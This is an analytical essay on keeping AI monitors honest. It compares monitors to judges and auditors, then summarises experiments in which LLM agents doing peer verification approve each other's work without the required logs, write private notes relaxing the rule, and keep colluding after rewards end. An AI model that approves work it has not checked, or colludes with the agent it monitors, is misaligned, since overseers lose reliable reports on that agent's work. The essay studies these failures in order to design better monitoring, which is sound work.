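Judges still have something to lose, since Congress can impeach them for misconduct and remove them from office. Hamilton opposed adding a power to remove them for incapacity. He wrote that nobody knew how to measure the faculties of the mind, and that any attempt would serve personal and party enmities more than justice. In the bribe condition, a secure and well-paid post means a large $L$, the loss from a false report. Because judges can be removed only for misconduct, an honest but unpopular ruling doesn't bring that loss.

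### Why a poor judge is easier to bribe

Taking away a judge's interest in the case removes the judge's own reason to favour one side, but a litigant can still supply a new one by offering a bribe. A good salary helps guard against this. An extra $10,000 means more to a judge who is behind with the rent, so that judge places a higher value, $v$, on each unit of a bribe. Losing a badly paid post is also a smaller loss, so $L$ is lower.

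Suppose half of any bribe reaches the judge. A litigant must then pay 120 to bribe a comfortable judge with $v = 1$ and $L = 60$, but only 20 to bribe a poor judge with $v = 2$ and $L = 20$.

The framers of the Constitution applied similar reasoning to legislators. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Compensation Clause*, they feared that unpaid members of Congress would turn to corruption to supplement their income. Aristotle had made much the same complaint about the ephors.

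Human practice therefore supports removing a monitor's stake in the task, but not removing its resources. Applying the whole proposal to courts would mean recruiting judges who have no savings and not paying them.

The second measure could still make sense for a machine, but only if it has no wants that a payment could serve. Unlike an unpaid judge, an AI monitor doesn't need to eat. If it is also indifferent to computing credit, wider access, staying in service and everything else the agent could arrange, then $v = 0$ and Hamilton's warning doesn't apply. If it has even one such want, an empty account leaves it in the same position as the unpaid judge. A developer can verify that the monitor's account is empty far more easily than that it has no such wants.

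A developer who isn't sure could instead give the monitor protections like those judges have. The hotel chain might guarantee the monitor computing time and a place in service for a year, with early replacement only for proven false reports. The monitor would have nothing to save or spend, but the buying agent would find it harder to threaten its position or offer to improve it. This would help only if the monitor cared about staying in service, which few developers would want to encourage. Developers would also want to be free to replace a monitor that was simply bad at its job. Hamilton's objection to removal for incapacity is weaker here, because the chain can test the monitor on orders with known faults. The team that runs the buying agent should still have no part in deciding whether to replace the monitor, since it might prefer one that objects less.

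### How well the rules have worked

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had broken the rule on shareholdings between 2010 and 2018. The ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies* counts 685 cases in which the judges or their families owned stock in a company involved. *Justice Roberts gets it wrong*, by the campaign group CREW, reports that 61 judges traded shares in a party while its case was open.

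According to GBH's *In a year-end report, Chief Justice John Roberts emphasizes judicial ethics* (2021), Roberts replied that the cases made up less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in the period, though he said that the courts had a duty to aim for full compliance. That percentage makes the rule look more effective than it was, because in most of those 2.5 million cases the judge owned no part of any company involved and so could not have broken it. A fairer test would be how often judges withdrew from cases in which they did own shares in a party.

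The judges' explanations were mostly mundane. The ABA Journal (2022) mentions faulty internal procedures, judges who didn't realise a spouse's shares counted, and others who thought an account run by a money manager was exempt. The courts already had software to screen for conflicts, which they had introduced after a Washington Post investigation in 2006 found many violations, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*.

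After the Journal's investigation, 56 of the judges told court clerks to notify the parties in 329 lawsuits that the judges should have withdrawn, as Senator Warren's office noted. The cases could then go to new judges and possibly receive new rulings. In May 2022, President Joe Biden signed the *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* (2022). Judges must now report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, and the courts must publish judges' financial disclosures in a searchable database, as the ABA Journal's *New law toughens stock disclosure requirements for federal judges* explains.

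A count of the cases in which judges failed to withdraw can't show whether their shares changed any ruling. Some of the shares probably didn't, since shares that a judge doesn't know about can't tempt her. An AI monitor's goals, however, can influence its verdicts even if nobody has identified them, and journalists can't look them up in a register as they can a judge's shares.

There is better evidence that judges respond to a stake in keeping their jobs. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 criminal sentences passed in the 1990s by Pennsylvania judges, who periodically had to face the voters. Sentences grew longer as a judge's next election approached. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or between four and six weeks per case. Their explanation is that voters notice a lenient sentence more readily than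 a harsh one. The effect did not depend on judges having a financial interest in any defendant's case.

This resembles the monitor that the hotel chain renews if it has reported the most faults. It could pass every check for shares, bonuses and side payments and still lean towards objecting, and lean further as the renewal date approached.

There is much less evidence on pay. The Heritage Foundation's *Judicial Compensation Clause* concludes that studies have not established a measurable relationship between judges' pay and their performance. This does little to refute the argument that poverty makes judges easier to bribe, because performance covers more than bribery and American federal judges are not poor. But it does mean that the argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

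### Drawing the judge by lot

Most federal trial courts in the United States assign new cases to judges at random, so a litigant who wants to win over a judge in advance doesn't know whom to approach. Suppose winning the case is worth 100 to the litigant, and winning over one judge through favours or donations costs 30. If the litigant knows who will hear the case, spending the 30 is worthwhile. If the court draws from ten judges, a favour to one of them has only a one in ten chance of being useful, so it is worth 10. Winning over all ten would cost 300, which is more than the case is worth.

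Random assignment protects less once the court announces the judge's name, because the litigant can then approach that judge directly. It mainly guards against influence that has to begin before then, such as Blankenship's campaign spending. It couldn't have helped Caperton, because five justices heard the appeal together. When two of Benjamin's colleagues stepped aside before the rehearing, he chose their replacements as acting chief justice. One of the replacements voted with him in the second 3–2 decision.

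A random draw is also useless if it includes only one judge. Until July 2022, a company that filed a patent suit in Waco, Texas, could count on getting Judge Alan Albright, the only federal district judge there. The chief judge of the district then ordered that new patent cases from Waco be divided at random among twelve judges.

The method relies on judges being different people, whom a litigant has to win over one at a time. Drawing from ten copies of one AI model would be much less effective, because an offer that worked on one copy would probably work on the others.

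### What a judge has that a monitor lacks

A lawsuit has an opposing side. Caperton watched Benjamin closely because he stood to lose $50 million, and he kept objecting until the case reached the Supreme Court. The buying agent has a reason to complain if the hotel monitor wrongly rejects an order, but perhaps neither system has one if the monitor wrongly approves it. The chain bears the loss but hasn't read the order, so no one is in a position to appeal. The chain would have to create an opposing side, for instance by having people review a sample of approved orders.

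Appeals also limit what a corrupt judge can sell. In *Tumey*, a higher court could overturn the mayor's view of the facts only if the evidence was so clearly against it as to suggest a mistake, bias or disregard of duty. The Supreme Court mentioned this among the features that made the system unfair. A monitor whose approval sends the order out immediately has even more to sell, because the chain may have paid for the linen before anyone reviews the decision.

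Judges also have reputations to protect. RealClearInvestigations' *131 Federal Judges Broke Financial-Conflict Law* (2021) quotes one of the judges, who told the Journal "I am mortified" and "I just blew it." Judges sign their rulings and spend years among lawyers who read them, so exposure hurts them even if they keep their salaries. A monitor started fresh for each order has no reputation to protect. Its lack of memory makes it hard to shame as well as hard to bribe with promises.

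Secure pay and tenure protect judges mainly from the government that employs them. A monitor is supposed to serve its principal, and making it independent of the principal could undermine that. The comparison works better when parts of the principal want different things, as when the hotel chain's buying department wants quick approvals and its head of purchasing wants to know about missing quotes. The monitor then needs protection from the department but not from the head of purchasing.

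The largest difference between judges and monitors may be conscience. Federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich", and their sense of fairness comes from decades of life outside the court. The law doesn't rely on conscience alone, since the Court in *Tumey* refused to assume that every mayor would be a man of the highest honour. But when the rules have removed a judge's interest in the case, conscience still gives the judge a reason to decide it correctly. A monitor gets its dispositions from training, which may be the same training that produced the agent it watches, as with Claudius and Seymour Cash. It has no life outside the job, so any preference for accurate reports has to come from that training.

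## What do the rules for auditors show?

An outside accounting firm checks a company's published accounts, and investors who have never seen the company's books rely on the firm's report. The company usually chooses the firm and pays its fee, while a judge in a similar position, paid by one of the litigants, would have to leave the case. If the company dislikes the report, it can look for a different firm next year.

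The hotel chain would be in the same position if its buying agent chose the monitor and paid it from the linen budget. Regulators have mostly kept this arrangement for auditors and added rules, so there is a long record of attempts to keep a checker honest without removing its largest stake. Research on auditing also includes a large randomised experiment, which research on judges lacks.

### Rules around the fee

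The main American rules are in Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. An auditor fails the rule's general standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality, so, as in *Tumey*, nobody has to prove actual bias.

Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and the SEC's staff apply the same thinking to unpaid fees. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) says that a client who leaves large fees unpaid for a long time may compromise its auditor's independence. The auditor then appears to have a direct interest in the client's results, presumably because a failing client might never pay. An AI monitor that was owed computing credit at the end of the quarter would have the same kind of stake, even if its account were empty.

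The staff also quote a 1989 SEC letter to Arthur Andersen, then a leading accounting firm, about auditors who enter profit-sharing ventures with their clients. According to the letter, such a venture creates a "unity of interest" that impairs the auditor's independence even if the audit was objective and critical. The equivalent rule for an AI monitor is that it should share no reward with the agent it watches.

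After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) summarises the rules that followed. They restrict the other services that a firm can sell to a company it audits, and they bar audit partners from earning pay for selling those services. A committee of the company's board must approve every service the auditor provides in advance.

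Some of the banned services would have auditors checking their own work. Keeping a client's books is the obvious case, but the SEC staff object even to translating the client's filings into English, because a translator has to choose words on management's behalf. A firm that bids for future consulting work while it is still the auditor also gives its audit team a reason to give way to management.

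Other rules limit how long and how closely auditors deal with a client. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Other audit partners must leave after seven years and stay away for two. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the firm loses its independence unless at least a year passes before the next audit begins. Without this cooling-off period, an auditor could go easy on a company in the hope of joining it soon afterwards.

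One of the staff's answers conflicts directly with the idea of a checker with nothing to lose. An auditor is no longer independent if a client agrees to cover the auditor's liability for its own negligence. In the bribe condition, such an agreement lowers $L$, the auditor's loss from a false report. If the client could remove the penalty for leniency, it wouldn't have to pay the auditor to be lenient.

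Financial-interest rules can also be too broad. The SEC amended Rule 2-01 in 2020 to concentrate on the relationships most likely to affect impartiality. It illustrated the problems with the old rule using the example of an audit partner who was still repaying her student loans.

The rules are under review again. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in December 2025 that AI was putting increasing pressure on auditor independence, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that Hohl denied the SEC wants to weaken the rules. Hohl mentioned a company that had complained that the independence restrictions left it no choice of auditor. Large multinationals already have few options because they can use only the biggest firms.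 A developer could have a similar problem if only a few AI models were capable enough to check its agents and most of them were related to those agents.

The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) describes a plan to update the staff's answers first, then work on the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises audit firms, and then perhaps revise the SEC's own rules. The SEC will not propose a new rule before 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that Hohl has suggested the board could do without separate independence rules.

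The board has meanwhile been revising its standard for audit firms' internal quality control, though the revisions don't change who pays for the audit. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their controls. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved an amended standard in November 2026, to take effect on 15 December.

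### An experiment that changed who pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures its air and water pollution in three seasons and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

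The existing system had many safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

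The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose or dismiss its auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
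4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system. These checks had no effect on anyone's pay, but they allowed a direct comparison.

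The old system produced false reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but only 41% met it in the repeat readings. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Honest auditors might also have recorded less pollution than the surprise visits did, because plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run cleaner that day. But that would hardly explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

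Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings showed. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

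Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

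### Which change did the work?

The Gujarat scheme removed auditors' stake in pleasing the client, but it also gave them a stake in being right, so it doesn't prove that the first change alone would make auditors report honestly. Random assignment and the flat fee removed the stake in pleasing the client, because a favourable report could no longer win an auditor more work from the plant or a better price. The repeat readings and the pay for accuracy added the stake in being right. The raised fee did some of both. It no longer depended on the verdict, but it made a place in the scheme worth more, and auditors could expect to lose that place if they filed false reports.

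Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together for every auditor in the new system. They had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show what assignment and a flat fee would have done alone. Even in the first year, when nobody had specified a penalty for inaccuracy, auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings.

They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could get around the flat fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with the checks. Under random assignment at the old price, auditors could not have afforded to do the measurements.

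The accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling gradually as plants became cleaner. At the start of the second year it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, which suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution until they were paid for accuracy. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because it assumes that nothing else changed at the same moment for only one group.

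The repeat readings may also have had a separate effect. Auditors who recently had a reading checked at one plant in the old system reported more accurately at other plants in that system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Duflo and colleagues also found that firms working under both systems were more honest where the new rules applied. This bears on the argument that a comfortable judge is harder to bribe than a poor one, because if extra income alone had made auditors more honest, these firms should have become more honest under both systems. They had the money either way. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. In the bribe condition, a better salary seems to help mainly by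 raising $L$, which it can do only if someone may discover the false report.

The hotel chain could copy the first three changes cheaply, but the rechecks might not influence its monitor. Auditors in Gujarat wanted to keep their fees and certificates, but a monitor with no stake has nothing similar to lose.

### Rotation and fees for other services

Gujarat's old system also shows that rotation can fail. A three-year limit on auditing the same plant was in force throughout, yet the reports were still largely false. Auditors who had to leave one plant needed another to hire them, so they still depended on clients as a group, and a reputation for leniency was as useful as before.

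Congress considered requiring companies to change their audit firm periodically. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not include the requirement. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes the omission to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. It also quotes Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had compared firm rotation and partner rotation with colleagues and saw little to gain from requiring both.

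An auditor who is new to a client has weaker ties to it but also knows less about it, and research on long relationships points both ways. In a 2006 study of Australian companies, Peter Carey and Roger Simnett found that partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that a distressed company might not survive, which fits the worry about familiarity. But in a 2002 study of American companies that went bankrupt, Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that auditors were more likely to have missed the danger in their early years with a client.

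Starting a fresh monitor for each order involves the same trade-off, but the hotel chain should lose less from rotation than a company that changes auditors, because the chain keeps the log of earlier orders. A departing audit firm takes much of its knowledge of the client with it.

The evidence on fees for services other than auditing is just as divided. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for such services showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. That same year, Mark DeFond, Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. They suggested that auditors' concern for their reputation and fear of lawsuits outweighed the temptation to go easy on clients.

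These studies compare companies that chose how much to buy from their auditors, so neither can establish cause as well as a randomised experiment. They also measure different things. An auditor might tolerate some flattering estimates but still refuse to stay silent about a likely bankruptcy, because investors would notice the bankruptcy and sue. A company that buys no other services still pays for its audit, so the studies compare larger stakes with smaller ones.

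Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### Bias without a bribe

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study judgement and decision-making, argued in 2002 that most bad audits result from unconscious bias rather than corruption. In their view, an auditor who has come to share a client's interests can't stay impartial by trying. Accounting requires a lot of judgement, for example about how much of a debt a customer will repay or how long a machine will last. People who want a certain answer examine the evidence against it more critically than the evidence for it, usually without noticing, so an auditor can sign a misleading report while believing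 it is accurate.

If that is right, threatening auditors with punishment for dishonesty won't help much, because they don't believe they are being dishonest. In the bribe condition, the auditor never compares $vkG$ with $L$. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore therefore wanted to remove the source of the bias, for example by giving auditors fixed terms during which the client couldn't dismiss them and after which it couldn't rehire them. Their argument is one of the better reasons to remove a checker's stake instead of adding a penalty.

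In one experiment, professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of a company's accounting. Some imagined that the company had hired them as its auditors, and others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. Those who imagined auditing the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the accounting rules. No real client was paying them, so imagining that they worked for the company seems to have been enough to shift their judgement.

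That counts against the proposal to remove stakes, because these auditors had none in the case. A monitor might be biased in the same way if its instructions described it as part of the buying team. But the auditors may have been acting as they thought a company's auditor would, and they faced no lawsuit if they were wrong. In an experiment also published in 2002, Ronald King found that managers' empty assurances made people playing auditors too trusting. Belonging to a group with its own norms could counteract the bias in his experiment, and real auditors answer to colleagues and a profession.

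Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of whether auditors' ties to clients can withstand a change in incentives. Mostly they couldn't, since the same firms reported very differently under the new system. But I don't think this does much to refute the idea that such ties can persist, because an auditor who writes down a pollution level without measuring it knows what is going on. The Gujarat experiment shows that changed incentives can reduce deliberate falsification, but it provides little evidence about an honest auditor who interprets a doubtful figure generously.

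### The five threats, applied to a monitor

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code many countries use as the basis for their own, lists five types of threat to an auditor's judgement. Only some of them depend on the auditor having something to gain.

| Threat | In an audit | At the hotel chain | Would removing stakes help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor owns shares in the client or needs its fees | The monitor scores points when rooms are fully stocked | Yes, if it also removes goals left by training |
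| Self-review | The auditor checks accounts it helped to prepare | The monitor recommends a supplier, then checks the order | No |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position | The monitor has to defend the buying agent's orders to the head of purchasing | Only if a reward for winning the argument is the cause |
| Familiarity | The auditor becomes too close to the client | The monitor gets used to missing quotes over two hundred orders | Little |
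| Intimidation | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor | The buying agent threatens a stream of complaints | Yes, if the monitor doesn't mind the consequences |

Removing a monitor's stakes works best against self-interest and intimidation, the two threats that depend on its preferences, but leaving it without resources isn't enough to prevent either.

The threats of advocacy and self-review depend more on the job the chain gives the monitor. The chain can address both by keeping the monitor out of the buying, so that it doesn't suggest suppliers, draft orders or argue for them. According to OnTarget CPA, an American accounting firm, the SEC considers a related question, whether the auditor would be acting as part of the client's management. Seymour Cash would have failed that test because it was both manager and monitor.

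Familiarity is the hardest of the five to apply to an AI monitor. Auditors grow close to a client over years of meetings and lunches, and a monitor that starts fresh with each order has no such history. But if it runs on the same model as the buying agent, it may find the agent's reasoning natural from the first order. It may also come close to reviewing its own work, because it might have made the same choice from the same quotes.

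According to SEC staff, a partner who has led a company's audit for three years and then joins another firm can lead the same company's audit for only two more, because rotation is meant to provide a fresh look. By the same reasoning, a restarted copy of the hotel monitor doesn't provide a fresh look, even under a new name. To get one, the chain would need a monitor whose judgement had developed differently.

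## Do AI agents go easy on each other when they are paid?

Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, which want clean reports. In the closest experiments, AI agents earn points for judging each other's work correctly, yet most end up approving it without the evidence they are supposed to demand.

### A log that never arrives

In the main experiment of *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), two agents called Alice and Bob play ten episodes and remember everything from the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent gets its own task, such as testing a short Python function against its specification to decide whether it has a bug. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. This is peer verification, so each agent monitors the other.

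An agent may accept its partner's work only on the basis of the complete work log, which records every tool call, and not a summary. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, according to *PROVE*, and each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters. The complete log therefore never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time, however good the work is.

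Regardless of the rule, an agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's work. It then learns whether it earned the points and why, and writes itself a private note for later episodes. The points matter because the instructions tell both agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. Earning them doesn't change the model's weights.

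Paying both agents for every correct verdict breaks the condition that a monitor share no reward with the agent it watches. It also gives each agent a stake in being right. It doesn't reward approval over rejection, because a correct rejection earns as much as a correct acceptance.

Shi, Zhang and Yang count an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs contained at least one such episode. *PROVE* rescores 10 of their 50 task sequences, which gives 100 episodes for each model:

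| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted | Agents' own tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |

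The agents obey at first. In a separate set of runs with Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted in the first episode, but every agent had accepted at least once by the sixth. After that, both agents accepted in 97.5% of episodes.

### Why accepting pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the partner's work is correct. An agent that hasn't seen the log can expect these points from its verdict:

$$\text{accept: } 10p \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } 10(1-p)$$

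Accepting earns more points on average than rejecting whenever $p$ is above one half. The agents in this game solve about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. Each agent also earns points from its partner's verdict, so each averages 17.4 points per episode if both always accept and 2.6 if both always reject.

Alice earns 7.4 points more by accepting than by rejecting even if Bob keeps rejecting, and the same is true for Bob. Consistent with this, the Qwen agents accepted without the log almost as often with a partner trained to keep to the rule (69% of verdicts) as with an ordinary partner (72.5%). In the bribe condition, the monitor's loss $L$ from approving without evidence is −7.4 points, which means the monitor gains by approving and needs no bribe.

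The hotel chain could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose it gives its monitor a point for every verdict that a later check confirms, and a software fault keeps the quotes from reaching the monitor. If 87 of every 100 orders are sound, approving everything earns 87 points and rejecting everything earns 13. A monitor that approved everything would look accurate but catch none of the bad orders. In the Qwen runs, about one verdict in ten approved work that was wrong.

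An obvious repair is to fine agents for approving bad work. *PROVE* works out how large the fine would have to be. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs $1+\lambda$. Accepting without evidence still pays better as long as

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The extra fine has to exceed about 11 points when $p = 0.87$, 36 when $p = 0.95$, and 196 when $p = 0.99$. The more reliable the monitored agent is, the larger the fine needed to make an uninformed monitor withhold approval. A principal would also need to know $p$, which is one of the things a monitor is there to find out.

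Points seem to explain only part of the collusion. If they explained all of it, pairs that solved more of their tasks would collude more, and the table fits that only roughly. The five models with the best task scores all colluded in at least 68% of episodes, but Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded most despite one of the lower scores, and Gemma 4 31B colluded least with a middling one. Models apparently also differ in how readily they reinterpret a rule that keeps losing them points.

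The agents recorded that reinterpretation in their private notes. After several rejections that turned out to be wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log, as did all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Claude agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 97.2% of the time after writing such a note, and never after writing a note that left the rule unchanged.

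This is closer to Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's account of auditors than to Tirole's. The agents decided that a summary was good enough because the summaries were usually right, and they didn't hide anything from each other or from the experimenter.

### When the reward stops

Cahyono's experiments in *Sticky Collusion* begin where those runs end, with pairs that already accept each other's work. They use a shorter version of the game, with only code tasks and two messages per agent. Cahyono treated collusion as established once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the whole conversation. There were 15 saved conversations for each of three models. Cahyono could resume each one many times and change one thing each time, so any difference between two versions comes from that change rather than from how the pair began.

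The resumed conversations ran for up to five more episodes. The table gives the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
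| Fine of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward made little difference to two of the models. When told of the change, one DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." Cahyono also deleted the passage about maximising reward from GPT-6-Luna's instructions, and the pairs still colluded in 59% of episodes. Pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work were no quicker to stop than pairs that had started doing so without an open agreement.

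The fine should have reversed the incentive to accept. If partners were right 87% of the time, accepting would earn 8.7 points minus the fine, or −1.3 on average, while rejecting would earn 1.3. Agents that saw only a lower score may not have connected it with the missing log. When a message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna mostly stopped, but the other two models mostly didn't. These tests lasted only four episodes, so the agents might have adjusted in longer ones.

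The collusion rate was zero when one agent was replaced because an episode counts as collusive only if both agents accept, and the newcomer never did. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The hotel chain has only one monitor, so this individual rate is the one that matters to it. A monitor that had learned to let missing quotes pass could keep doing so after the chain replaced the buying agent, even without the new agent's cooperation.

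While the reward continued, the newcomers also learned to accept. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced agent remained, and in 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs returned to colluding in every run, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs when a different model was brought in to form a mixed pair.

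Simple repetition does not explain the habit. Cahyono took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough for acceptance. Despite that history, each model accepted in at least 29 of its first 30 verdicts. By contrast, agents with a history of accepting kept breaking the original rule after the reward was gone.

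The most effective fix was to let the complete logs through. Colluding agents then rejected faulty work about as reliably as agents with wiped memories. The hotel chain should therefore make sure its monitor can obtain the quotes before worrying about the monitor's motives.

### What the memory carries

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history. When Cahyono wiped only part of the memory, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding if it lost the record of past messages, and colluded in only 26% of episodes if it lost the reasons agents had given for earlier verdicts. Losing its private notes made much less difference. DeepSeek kept colluding in close to 100% of episodes whichever part it lost.

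In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the rewards ended. Agents that could remember the last five continued for a while, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Six to ten episodes after the rewards ended, agents with full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes. For this model, remembering the rewards seems to have sustained the collusion, because remembering only unrewarded collusion didn't.

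These results favour starting a fresh monitor for each order. New agents in this game began by rejecting, even when the reward was running and their partner was already accepting, and a fresh monitor would always be in its first episode. However, a log that includes earlier approvals, with plausible reasons for waiving the third quote, would give the monitor much of what sustained the habit in GPT-6-Luna. Cahyono didn't test whether an agent picks up the habit by reading another agent's record, but the chain could avoid that risk by showing its monitor past orders and prices without past verdicts.

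### Never paid and no longer paid

Cahyono also ran 15 pairs of each model for ten episodes without reward. In those 450 episodes, the two agents never both accepted. Pairs that had earned points mostly kept colluding after a notice that the points had stopped.

The comparison supports giving a monitor no stake from the beginning. It also counts against rewarding a monitor during development and turning the reward off before use, because the monitor may keep going easy on other agents after the reward ends.

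But the pairs that never earned points also received no feedback on their verdicts, so they were never told that they had rejected good work. *PROVE* attributes the slide into collusion to that message. In its Qwen runs, 58% of the rejections that drew such feedback were followed by an unverified acceptance in the next episode. The unpaid agents may have kept to the rule because they had nothing to gain, or because nobody contradicted them. Cahyono's design can't separate these explanations because it added or removed the reward and the feedback together.

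The difference matters at the hotel chain, where the monitor might earn nothing and still get complaints from the buying department every time it held up a sound order, while most of the bad orders it let through went unnoticed. An experiment with feedback but no points would show whether feedback alone is enough to make a monitor more lenient.

An agent that never receives the log can obey the rule without effort by rejecting everything. The unpaid pairs' record therefore shows that they didn't drift. It doesn't show that they would have read a long log carefully, and a monitor with no reason to prefer a true report might not.

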